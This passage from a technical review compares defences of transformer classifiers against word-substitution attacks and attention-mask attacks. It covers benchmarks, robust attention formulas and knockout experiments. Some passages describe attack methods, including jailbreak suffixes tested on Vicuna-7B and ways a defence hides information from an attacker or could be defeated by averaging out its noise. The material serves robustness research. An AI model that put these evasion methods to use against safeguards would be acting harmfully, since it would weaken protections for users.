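The ReClor scores under attack also mostly follow clean accuracy. S-Attend is 2.4 points ahead of FreeLB on the original questions, but TextFooler's alterations lower its score by 1.4 points and FreeLB's by only 0.2. The remaining 1.2-point lead comes from S-Attend answering more of the original questions correctly. On DREAM, FreeLB, CreAT and S-Attend all lose between 9 and 11 points. The augmented models lose fewer than 4 but start from a much lower clean accuracy.

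Yoo and Qi provide a direct measure of how misleading a fixed set can be, because they tested the same trained models both ways. First they collected 1,000 altered texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT, and counted how many the A2T-trained model got right. Then they ran the attack again on the trained model itself. These are the results for TextFooler:

| Dataset | Old altered texts that the trained model gets right | Success rate of the attack on ordinary BERT | Success rate of a new attack on the trained model |
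|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| MR film reviews | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On Yelp, adversarial training corrected 87% of the failures when measured on the fixed set of altered reviews, but a new attack succeeded slightly more often on the trained model than on the ordinary one. On IMDB, the trained model classified the old altered reviews almost as accurately as unaltered ones, but a new TextFooler attack could still change about two thirds of its answers.

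Fixed sets of altered text can be hard even for defended models. AdvGLUE, a benchmark of sentences that other researchers altered in advance, includes a version of SST-2. BERT-base gets 32.3% of it right, and FreeLB training does not help (31.6%). Continued pre-training with CreAT raises the score only to 35.3%. These sentences evidently fool many models. The altered ReClor texts do not, since every defended model got them right about as often as the originals.

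### Benchmarks that attack each defended model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, set out to compare defences fairly by running each attack on each defended model. They tested ten existing defences and one of their own on 1,000 texts per dataset, with four limits on the attacker:

- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG's News, where texts average 44 words, and 10% on IMDB, where they average 208.
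- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
- A sentence encoder must rate the altered text at least 0.84 similar to the original.
- The attack may query the model at most 50 times per word of the text, or about 2,200 times for an average AG's News item.

With BERT as the base model, accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Training | AG's News, clean | AG's News, TF | AG's News, BA | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TF | IMDB, BA |
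|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB loses 63 points to TextFooler on AG's News but only 0.2 points on the altered ReClor questions. The difference in how the researchers tested the models explains this gap much better than the difference in tasks, which should have made ReClor harder to defend, since the ordinary model kept only 0.8% there. Data augmentation hardly affected clean accuracy on either dataset, which again contradicts the claim that it always greatly reduces it.

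FreeLB++, the benchmark team's own variant, removes the limit $\epsilon$ and takes many more gradient steps, up to 30 on AG's News. In a separate test with ordinary PGD training, raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 43.6%. This supports the suspicion that the usual limit is too small to include realistic word changes. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the search covers too little of the embedding space. However, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB under BERT-Attack on AG's News, so a wider search does not help against every attack.

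The benchmark also showed that a defence can look strong by hiding information from the attack. SAFER, a randomized smoothing method, classifies many versions of a text with randomly replaced words. Under TextFooler on AG's News, it kept 78.6% accuracy when the versions voted on a label, but only 31.8% when it averaged their scores. TextFooler ranks words by small changes in confidence, which near-unanimous votes hide. A stronger attack that needed only the labels might do better against the voting version. The same caution would apply to a version of S-Attend that voted over random masks, except where it could prove that no attack within a given limit would succeed.

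Two benchmarks from 2023 repeat parts of this comparison. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, adopted the same guidelines for the attacker. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, also ran each attack on each model, and kept the best of three training runs for every rival defence. Their results for BERT-base on IMDB under TextFooler are far apart:

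| Benchmark | Ordinary | FreeLB | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2021) | 10.3% | 29.4% | 19.0% |
| Hoang and colleagues | 11.9% | 28.9% | Not tested |
| Moon and colleagues | 5.9% | 10.5% | 32.0% |

FreeLB scores 10 points higher than data augmentation in one benchmark and more than 20 points lower in another. Scores for an undefended model can also vary widely between benchmarks. On AG's News under TextFooler, ordinary BERT kept 19.1% accuracy in the 2021 benchmark and 36.8% in the one by Hoang and colleagues, despite nominally identical attack limits. FreeLB's gain over BERT was more stable, at 12.5 and 13.1 points. A gain of one or two points, as in the S-Attend comparison, is much smaller than the differences that training and attack settings can produce.

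Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler, which adds random noise inside the model during use so that attackers misjudge which words matter. Adding it to FreeLB raised accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler attacks from 49.9% to 63.2%. They acknowledge that an attacker could average out the noise by repeating each query, but they did not test this attack. Moon and colleagues left FreeLB++ out of their comparison because of a reported problem reproducing its results, so its lead in the 2021 benchmark needs independent confirmation.

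All of these benchmarks predate S-Attend, so none includes it. The models they test are small by today's standards, mostly BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. The benchmarks are useful here mainly because S-Attend's evaluation also uses BERT-base. A convincing test of S-Attend would train several copies of each model, run TextFooler and BERT-Attack on every copy under the same limits, and include sentiment or news classification, where results for other defences already exist.

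### Adversarial Self-Attention against adversarial training

Adversarial Self-Attention, which trains a model against learned attention masks, has been through a more careful comparison, though without a live attacker. In that study, Wu and colleagues compared it with FreeLB and with SMART, a method that penalizes a model for changing its output when its embeddings change slightly. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question:

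| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | QNLI | PAWS-QQP | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 39.7% |
| FreeLB | 85.3% | 91.1% | 86.3% | 39.6% |
| SMART | 85.5% | 91.6% | 85.8% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial Self-Attention | 85.0% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 40.8% |

The averages cover five runs for PAWS-QQP and HellaSWAG and three for the other datasets. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the lead over FreeLB is more than five standard errors on HellaSWAG but only about 1.6 on PAWS-QQP, where results varied more. On MNLI, both competing methods did slightly better.

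The method in that study most similar to S-Attend, random masking with a consistency term, roughly matched FreeLB on PAWS-QQP and beat it by 0.9 points on HellaSWAG. These results are better evidence than the S-Attend table that masking can compete with adversarial training, but they only measure accuracy on hard examples, and S-Attend has no consistency term.

CreAT was not part of that comparison, but it was tested on two of the same tasks. It added 1.1 points to BERT-base on HellaSWAG, the same as Adversarial Self-Attention. On DREAM it added 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 for Adversarial Self-Attention. The gains come from separate experiments, so they do not show which method is better. They suggest, however, that perturbing embeddings can improve accuracy as much as masking attention, provided that the perturbations disturb the encoder.

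Resistance to word attacks does not seem to depend on training with disturbed attention. Wu and colleagues also observed that FreeLB and SMART hardly change a model's attention maps. FreeLB still improved accuracy in every benchmark that attacked the trained model directly, and CreAT, which disturbs attention more, did no better than FreeLB overall in the S-Attend comparison.

### Training costs

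The cost of these methods depends mainly on how many times the model has to process each text before it updates its parameters:

| Method | Times the model processes each text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| S-Attend | 1 |
| Adversarial Self-Attention | 2 |
| FreeLB with two or three steps | 2 or 3 |
| CreAT with one or two steps | 3 or 4 |
| FreeLB++ | 10 on IMDB, 30 on AG's News |

CreAT needs two more passes than it has search steps, because it also trains on the original text and on the finished perturbation. Measured times for the other methods broadly agree with these counts. Adversarial Self-Attention was slightly faster than two-step FreeLB, while SMART and three-step FreeLB took three to four times as long as ordinary training.

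Data augmentation has a different drawback, because the developer has to spend time running the attacks. In Yoo and Qi's tests, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 17 seconds each. Attacking a fifth of their 20,000 training reviews at that speed would take 19 hours. The attack in A2T would take under 7 hours, but the developer has to repeat it for each round of adversarial training.

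None of the training methods in the table slows down the finished model, but randomized smoothing does. Hoang and colleagues found that BERT took 75 seconds to process the IMDB test set with or without FreeLB training, and 1,772 seconds with SAFER, a randomized smoothing method.

S-Attend therefore takes the least computation of these defences, and it could be worth using even if it protected a model somewhat less well than FreeLB. It saves little time on BERT-base, because fine-tuning usually takes an hour or less and FreeLB would add only an hour or two. The time saved would matter more for large models, but Liong and colleagues did not test S-Attend on them.

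## Attention formulas designed to resist perturbation

S-Attend and adversarial training change how a model learns, but the trained model still computes attention in the usual way. Other researchers have changed the attention formula or the queries and keys that go into it. They tested four such designs on altered text, images or both, but not on altered attention masks, so the effect of those masks can so far only be inferred from the formulas.

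### ProTransformer: an average that resists outliers

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that the weighted average in an attention row also solves a least-squares problem. With weights $a_j$ and values $v_j$, it is the point $z$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j a_j\,\|v_j - z\|^2$$

Because the distances are squared, one distant value can change the output a lot. For example, a row with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1 has an output of 1. If an attacker swaps the last word and its value becomes −9, the output falls to 0, even though that word has only a tenth of the weight.

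ProTransformer replaces the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. The simplest is the plain distance, known as $\ell_1$. The Huber penalty squares short distances and treats long ones like $\ell_1$. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) stops growing altogether beyond a threshold $\gamma$. To find the new output, the program starts from the ordinary average and reweights the values over several rounds. For MCP, each round computes

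$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j r_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j r_j}, \qquad r_j = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\; 0\right)$$

With $\gamma = 4$, the factors $r_j$ in the example are 0.75, 0.58, 1 and 0. The zero factor removes the outlier, and the output returns to 0.96 after one round and 0.99 after two.

Real word swaps are less extreme. In BERT's attention layers on IMDB reviews, Hou and colleagues found that swapped-in words tend to lie farther from the correct output than the words they replace, but their average squared distances were only about 6 to 8 (distances of about 2.5 to 2.8). At the default $\gamma = 4$, the formula reduces the weight of such words without removing them.

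A developer can insert this step into a trained model without retraining it, though the threshold needs tuning. The step slows the model down. On AG's News, BERT took 6.1 milliseconds per run without it, 14.3 with three rounds and 19.9 with five.

Hou and colleagues ran four attacks on each model. Like TextFooler, PWWS swaps words for synonyms. DeepWordBug introduces typos, and TextBugger does both. These are the accuracies under attack on AG's News:

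| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 19.7% | 31.7% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| BERT with FreeLB | 94.2% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| BERT with data augmentation | 94.1% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 42.4% | 62.6% |
| ProTransformer ($\ell_1$) | 94.2% | 23.8% | 43.8% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| ProTransformer (MCP) | 93.2% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
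| ProTransformer (MCP) with data augmentation | 94.0% | 56.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Without any training, ProTransformer with MCP does about as well as FreeLB. The best results come from combining it with what Hou and colleagues call adversarial training, which this report calls adversarial data augmentation. Before each round of training, they add 1,000 texts altered by the same attack that they use in the test, which favours this defence. The combination also requires training the model, unlike ProTransformer alone. Under TextFooler, MCP gains 19.5 points, augmentation 22.4 and the combination 37.1. This is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods seem to prevent largely different errors.

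The results on IMDB are more mixed. Under TextFooler, MCP raised accuracy from 11.8% to 22.1%, less than FreeLB (25.1%) or augmentation (33.6%), while the combination reached 42.0%. Under the other three attacks, MCP alone beat both FreeLB and augmentation.

Clean accuracy can fall further than the summary figures show. Hou and colleagues report that DistilBERT's accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rises from 7.9% to 28.2% under TextFooler and from 62.5% to 63.3% on clean text. But their detailed results show that the two improved figures come from different thresholds. The threshold that gave 28.2% under attack gave 56.0% on clean text, and the one that gave 63.3% on clean text gave only 9.4% under attack.

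In LLaMA-7B, the MCP and $\ell_1$ penalties reduced clean accuracy too much, so Hou and colleagues recommend Huber-based penalties for large models. With a Huber penalty in the chatbot Vicuna-7B, the success rate of jailbreaks that add a meaningless suffix to a harmful request fell from 91.8% to 1.8%. However, the test used a fixed set of suffixes designed for Vicuna without the penalty, and the paper's abstract gives an average improvement of only 10.4% against jailbreaks. The result also depends heavily on the threshold between short and long distances. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 brought the success rate back up to 70%.

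On CIFAR-10 images, the method raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 0.3% to 33.4% under the strongest PGD attack tested, which took only seven gradient steps. Values beyond the MCP threshold have a factor of exactly zero, which could also hide useful gradients from the attacker. A stronger attack might therefore do more damage.

There is little reason to expect a robust average to protect against masks, because it can ignore an outlying value but can't restore one that a mask has removed. It may even change more than an ordinary average. Suppose "brilliant", "slow" and "film" have weights of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 and values of 2, −1 and 0. Blocking "brilliant" lowers the ordinary average from 0.76 to −0.58, while the exact $\ell_1$ solution, which is the weighted median, drops from 2 to −1.

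### Alignment Attention: matching queries and keys

Alignment Attention keeps the ordinary formula and changes the queries and keys through an extra term in the training loss. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment Attention by Matching Key and Query Distributions*, note that each head uses two separate matrices to place queries and keys in the same space. If the queries end up in one region and the keys in another, a token's query and key may be pushed apart. Fine-tuning therefore minimizes

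$$-\log p_\theta(y|x) + \lambda\, D(Q, K)$$

where $D$ measures how different the queries in each head are from the keys, as groups, and $\lambda$ is 0.01.

One version of $D$ trains a small classifier to tell queries from keys, while the model learns to make them indistinguishable. Another is a transport cost, the least average distance needed to move the queries onto the keys. If two tokens have queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keys (0, 1) and (1, 0), this distance is zero because the two groups contain the same points. Each token's query can still differ from its key, so the model can still connect different words.

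Zhang and colleagues expect well-aligned queries and keys to be harder to disturb, but they don't derive this from the loss. Their evidence is a test of ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT that shares parameters between layers. They attacked the fine-tuned models directly with TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, which replaces words with BERT's predictions much as BERT-Attack does. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, so higher is better. The aligned model uses a form of transport cost that did best overall:

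| Attack | Ordinary, average of five tasks | Aligned, average of five tasks | Ordinary, SST-2 | Aligned, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 11.5% | 15.4% | 7.0% | 13.9% |
| TextBugger | 23.5% | 29.8% | 40.1% | 57.6% |
| BAE | 29.6% | 31.0% | 13.9% | 17.5% |

TextFooler still succeeded about 85% of the time on average. On RTE, the aligned model resisted TextFooler slightly less often than the ordinary one (15.3% against 16.2%), although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent. With about 1,000 attacks per model, the average gain of 1.4 points under BAE could partly be sampling error. The gains on SST-2 under TextFooler and TextBugger are too large to be explained by sampling error.

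The method adds little computation at run time because the extra term is needed only in training. In a model that answers questions about images, the term lengthened each training step from 0.25 to 0.36 seconds. The model's accuracy rose by 0.3 points on ordinary images and by 1.0 point when the researchers added random noise to the image features.

In one example from the image model, alignment made the attention weights more concentrated, whereas DropAttention spreads them out. If alignment also concentrates attention in language models, blocking a single entry could remove more of a row's weight, so a model that resists word swaps might not resist masks.

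### QUEST: keys of equal length

An attention score depends on the lengths of the query and the key as well as the angle between them. A long key can attract attention from many queries, even those that point in a rather different direction. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, remove this advantage by scaling every key to length 1:

$$\text{softmax}\big(Q\bar{K}^T\big)V, \qquad \bar{k}_j = \frac{k_j}{\|k_j\|}$$

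The formula also omits the division by $\sqrt{d}$, so each score is the length of the query times the cosine of the angle between the query and the key. The angle alone determines which token ranks highest, and the query's length determines how concentrated the weights are.

Suppose a query of length 4 is compared with two keys. One has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and the other has length 6 and a cosine of 0.5. With $d = 4$, the ordinary scores are 3.6 and 6, so the longer key gets 92% of the weight. In QUEST, the scores are 3.6 and 2, so the better-aligned key gets 83%.

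Govindarajan and colleagues argue that ordinary training can make a model persistently rely on superficial cues. When a cue lowers the loss, its key grows longer and draws more attention. The queries that use it also grow, and other tokens contribute less to learning. They tested this on an artificial task in which half the training examples contained a misleading shortcut. Models using QUEST learned the correct solution in 58% of runs across all the training settings tried, more often than models using the other formulas.

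The change is simple to program, but Govindarajan and colleagues trained their models with it from scratch. For language, they used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and replaced random words with the token "AAA". Nothing in this test searches for damaging replacements, so it measures resistance to random corruption, unlike TextFooler. Lower perplexity is better:

| Model | Formula | Clean text | 5% of words replaced | Ratio |
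|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (44 million parameters) | Ordinary | 34.08 | 60.94 | 1.79 |
| Small | QUEST | 33.97 | 61.06 | 1.80 |
| Medium (90 million) | Ordinary | 28.85 | 55.01 | 1.91 |
| Medium | QUEST | 28.48 | 54.53 | 1.91 |
| Transformer-XL (151 million) | Ordinary | 23.59 | 44.17 | 1.87 |
| Transformer-XL | QUEST | 23.32 | 43.51 | 1.87 |

QUEST's gains are at most about 1.5%, and the small QUEST model was slightly worse than the ordinary one when 5% of the words were replaced. The ratios show that corruption multiplied perplexity by almost the same factor with both formulas, so QUEST was hardly more robust here, though it was a slightly better language model.

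The results on images are stronger. Govindarajan and colleagues trained small vision transformers on ImageNet and attacked each one directly. FGSM takes a single gradient step, SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks:

| Formula | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.5% | 54.2% | 43.7% | 47.2% | 26.6% |
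| QUEST | 73.3% | 56.9% | 45.3% | 50.7% | 27.3% |

QUEST's gain of 0.7 points under AutoAttack was no larger than its gain on clean images. In the next larger model, however, QUEST raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.2% to 41.0% and clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Image maps in the same study suggest that QUEST spreads a model's focus over more of an object. If its attention weights are also more even, blocking one entry would remove less of a row's output. But QUEST does not limit how much a mask can change a score, and a query vector can still be long enough to put nearly all its weight on one token.

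### Differential attention: cancelling noise at a price

Differential attention computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys and subtracts one from the other. *DiffCLIP* (2025), which applies it to a model that matches images with text, gives the formula

$$(A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$$

where $\lambda$ is learned. The aim is to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the first map and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the second. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the result is 0.2, 0 and 0, so only the first token counts.

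This might seem to make a model more robust, but Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show how it can do the opposite. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to the input, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The gradient of the combined map then satisfies

$$\|g_1 - \lambda g_2\|^2 = \|g_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|g_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta$$

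If both gradients have length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the combined gradient has length 0.2 when they point the same way and 1.8 when they point in opposite directions. Noise that moves both maps together mostly cancels. An attacker looks for an input change that raises a weight in one map and lowers it in the other, so that the subtraction adds the two effects.

The differential map can be more sensitive than an ordinary attention map even when its two gradients aren't opposite. If the ordinary map's gradient also had length 1, the differential map would be more sensitive whenever $\cos\theta$ was below 0.4. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite gradients, because the subtraction is useful only if the two maps treat the same tokens differently. This part of the argument is informal, but they found that opposite gradients dominated in single-layer models trained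 on CIFAR images.

Takahashi and colleagues tested only attacks on images. In single-layer models, differential attention was more vulnerable than ordinary attention in every comparison. The attack success rate depended strongly on the starting value of $\lambda$. An attack succeeds here if it changes the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 1/255 of the full range, the success rate was 41% at 0.5, 85% at the default of 0.8 and 42% at 0.95. According to the formula, a larger $\lambda$ should increase sensitivity if the gradients stay the same, which explains the rise but not the fall. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive cancellation. Among pre-trained models, DiffCLIP was more vulnerable than CLIP on the COCO image collection, but the two were close on ImageNet.

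Depth changed the result. On CIFAR-10, Takahashi and colleagues compared models with 1 to 12 layers. At the 1/255 limit, attacks succeeded less often on deeper differential models, which eventually became more robust than ordinary ones. At 4/255, attacks succeeded at high rates on both types. The proposed explanation is that each layer cancels some of the disturbance left by the previous one. If $L$ is a layer's sensitivity and $\alpha$ the share of the disturbance that survives cancellation, the disturbance after $D$ layers is at most proportional to

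$$(\alpha L_{\text{diff}})^D$$

compared with $L_{\text{ord}}^D$ for ordinary attention. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that differential attention is weaker below some depth and stronger above it. But this doesn't follow if the factors are constant. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $L_{\text{diff}} = 1.2$ and $L_{\text{ord}} = 1$, the differential bound is already lower after one layer, at 0.96 against 1. Raising both sides to a higher power never changes which is larger, so a crossover requires the factors to vary with depth.

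In a test of four-layer models on Tiny ImageNet, attacks with a perturbation size of 1/255 succeeded on 28.2% of images when the model used differential attention and 23.1% when it used ordinary attention. At 4/255, the rates were 63.2% and 64.9%. Differential attention was still weaker against the smaller perturbations, where depth was supposed to help most.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with changes of up to 1/255 cut the attack success rate from 85% to 43%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 73.8%.

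Differential attention would also give an attacker with a mask a new target, because blocking a token in the second map removes the cancellation for that token. In the three-token example, blocking the second token in the second map changes the map's weights to 0.67, 0 and 0.33. The combined weights become 0.07, 0.2 and −0.07, so the model's focus moves from the first token to the second, which it had been ignoring.

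## Whether fragile attention explains fragility to word changes

The developers of these attention formulas tested them on altered inputs but not on altered masks. Robustness to one would suggest robustness to the other if both kinds of error had the same cause. Liong and colleagues start from that idea. They write that "the vulnerability of a language model derives from its architecture and inner mechanism", and they study self-attention to find out why small word changes mislead models. They don't set out the reasoning step by step, but it needs three claims:

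1. A model's predictions depend on its particular attention pattern, so disturbing the pattern can change the answer.
2. Word changes mislead a model by disturbing its attention.
3. Training that protects a model against attention masks also protects it against word changes, and the reverse.

HackAttend's success rates are relevant only to the first claim. The attack doesn't change the input words, so its results can't show what happens inside a model when those words change.

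### Do predictions depend on the attention pattern?

Researchers often display a model's attention weights as a heatmap and treat the highlighted words as the reasons for its prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this were right, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They took trained models, kept everything except the attention weights fixed, and searched for $k$ alternative sets of weights $\alpha^{(i)}$ that were as far as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and from each other:

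$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\,\hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big] \leq \epsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and 0.69, its maximum, when two sets of weights cover entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. For text classification, Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, so with two labels the probability of "positive" could move by at most one percentage point. Conversely, HackAttend looks for a small change to attention that alters the answer.

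For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights favored "waste" and the alternative weights favored "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases, a confident "negative". Shuffling the weights at random changed that output by a median of only 0.006. A classifier that detected diabetes from hospital discharge notes was an exception. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in each note clearly indicated the diagnosis.

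Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen separately for each text do not belong to any working model. They also noted that the weights for an average IMDB review, which has 179 tokens, all feed into one output number. Many sets of weights can produce the same number, and finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

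They therefore trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. With $a$ for the new model and $b$ for the original, the loss for each text was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

On IMDB, one such model had an average JSD of 0.41 from the original weights, while its predictions differed by only 0.014. So working models with quite different attention exist, although the differences were less extreme than those found one text at a time. Some of the variation is also ordinary, since retraining the same classifier from another random seed already changed its attention considerably on notes without diabetes.

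Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest experiment says more about whether predictions depend on attention. They trained models whose attention weights were always uniform and compared them with ordinary ones. The scores are F1, which here penalizes both missed and false positives:

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
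| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG's News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 |

The two topic classifiers hardly needed attention, but the uniform models were trained without it from the start. A model that has learned to use attention could still fail when someone removes part of it.

These results come from recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so they don't transfer directly to BERT. The recurrent networks process the text in both directions and carry information from each word to the next, so the vector for "was" can already contain information about "waste" before the attention layer averages the word vectors. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, the attention weights agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. On IMDB,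 the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In BERT, which has no recurrence, information can move between tokens only through attention.

### Knockout experiments on transformers

Researchers use attention knockout to find out which connections in a transformer matter. Like HackAttend, it sets some attention scores to minus infinity, but researchers choose the connections to test a hypothesis and compare the result with controls. The experiment on option names in Laya used attention knockout.

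Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, studied how models connect a cultural item with a group of people. In one question, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui and can choose (a) a Chinese person, (b) a white American or (c) either. Models usually choose (c). The researchers measured this preference as

$$S = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)}$$

They then replaced the related group (here, the Chinese person) with an unrelated one and recorded how much $S$ changed. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, $S$ changed by 3.45 on average, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of more than 30.

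When Floro and Benedetto blocked attention from the related group's name to the item in three heads, the difference shrank by 23.5%, to a factor of about 14. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, blocking these connections in two or three heads reduced the difference by 9.0% to 23.5%. In the four instruction-tuned models, blocking the unrelated group's connections in the same heads increased it by 5% to 6%. Blocking the related group's connections in random heads from the same layers hardly changed it, and none of 400 such trials reduced it as much as blocking the chosen heads did.

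A few specific connections therefore influence the output, although most of the effect remained without them. The percentages for the four base models, which had no instruction tuning, are less informative because their differences in $S$ were only 0.04 to 0.19 to begin with.

Blocking attention can also correct a model's mistakes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which models often complete as if "not" were missing. From a chosen layer upwards, they let the current token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no content. For comparison, they skipped the later layers altogether. An answer counted as correct if the model preferred it to the answer for the prompt without "not":

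| Model | Accuracy of the unaltered model | Gain from restricting late attention | Gain from skipping later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 20.7 points | 16.4 points |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 17.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 16.4 points | 10.0 points |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 14.7 points | 7.6 points |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 8.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 7.8 points | 1.8 points |

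Restricting attention helped more than skipping the layers, so the errors came largely from attention in the late layers, while other parts of those layers were useful. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues give results for each model's best starting layer, which they chose using the same prompts. Even so, the gains are further evidence that predictions depend on attention and that some of this attention makes predictions worse.

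### Harmless large changes and harmful small ones

Jain and Wallace found large changes to attention that did not affect the model's answer, while HackAttend found small ones that did. Both findings can be true of the same model, because the effect of a change depends on which tokens gain and lose weight.

Suppose a head attends to four words, and a positive output means a favorable review:

| Word | Value | Original weight | After a shift to "superb" | After a shift to "slow" |
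|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "superb" | 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| "slow" | −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| "film" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Output** | | **0.70** | **0.70** | **−0.05** |

Moving 0.40 of the weight from "brilliant" to "superb" leaves the output unchanged because the two words have the same value, but moving only 0.25 from "brilliant" to "slow" turns the output negative.

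Long texts offer far more room for harmless changes. In a two-label classifier with one attention layer, a change to the attention weights has no effect if the weights still sum to 1 and the output number stays the same. For a 179-token review, these two conditions leave 177 independent directions in which the weights can move without affecting the prediction. Finding damaging changes means searching outside these directions.

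Predictions thus depend on certain connections and not on the whole attention pattern. This dependence is enough for HackAttend to work, but it doesn't mean attention is especially vulnerable, since an equally targeted change elsewhere in the model might do as much damage.

### Do word changes mislead models through attention?

Liong and colleagues support the second claim with one film review, in which BERT-Attack changed "solid" to "hard". Their heatmaps show one attention head, the fourth in layer 10. For the original review, the ordinary model's attention in that head centered on "solid" and "examination". The researchers attribute the model's error after the swap to its reliance on word matching.

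A heatmap shows only the weights, but changing a word also changes its value vector. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, separate the two effects. For a single row of attention, with $w'$ and $v'$ for the weights and values after the change, the split is

$$\Delta o = \underbrace{\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,v_i}_{\text{shifted attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w'_i\,(v'_i - v_i)}_{\text{changed values}}$$

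Here is how it could work for the film review, with invented numbers:

| Word | Weight before | Value before | Weight after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "solid", then "hard" | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| "examination" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| "crisis" | 0.30 | −1 | 0.36 | −1 |

The output falls from 0.70 to −0.56. Changed values contribute −1.00 to this change and shifted attention only −0.26, although a heatmap showing attention moving from "hard" to "crisis" would look like a good explanation for the error.

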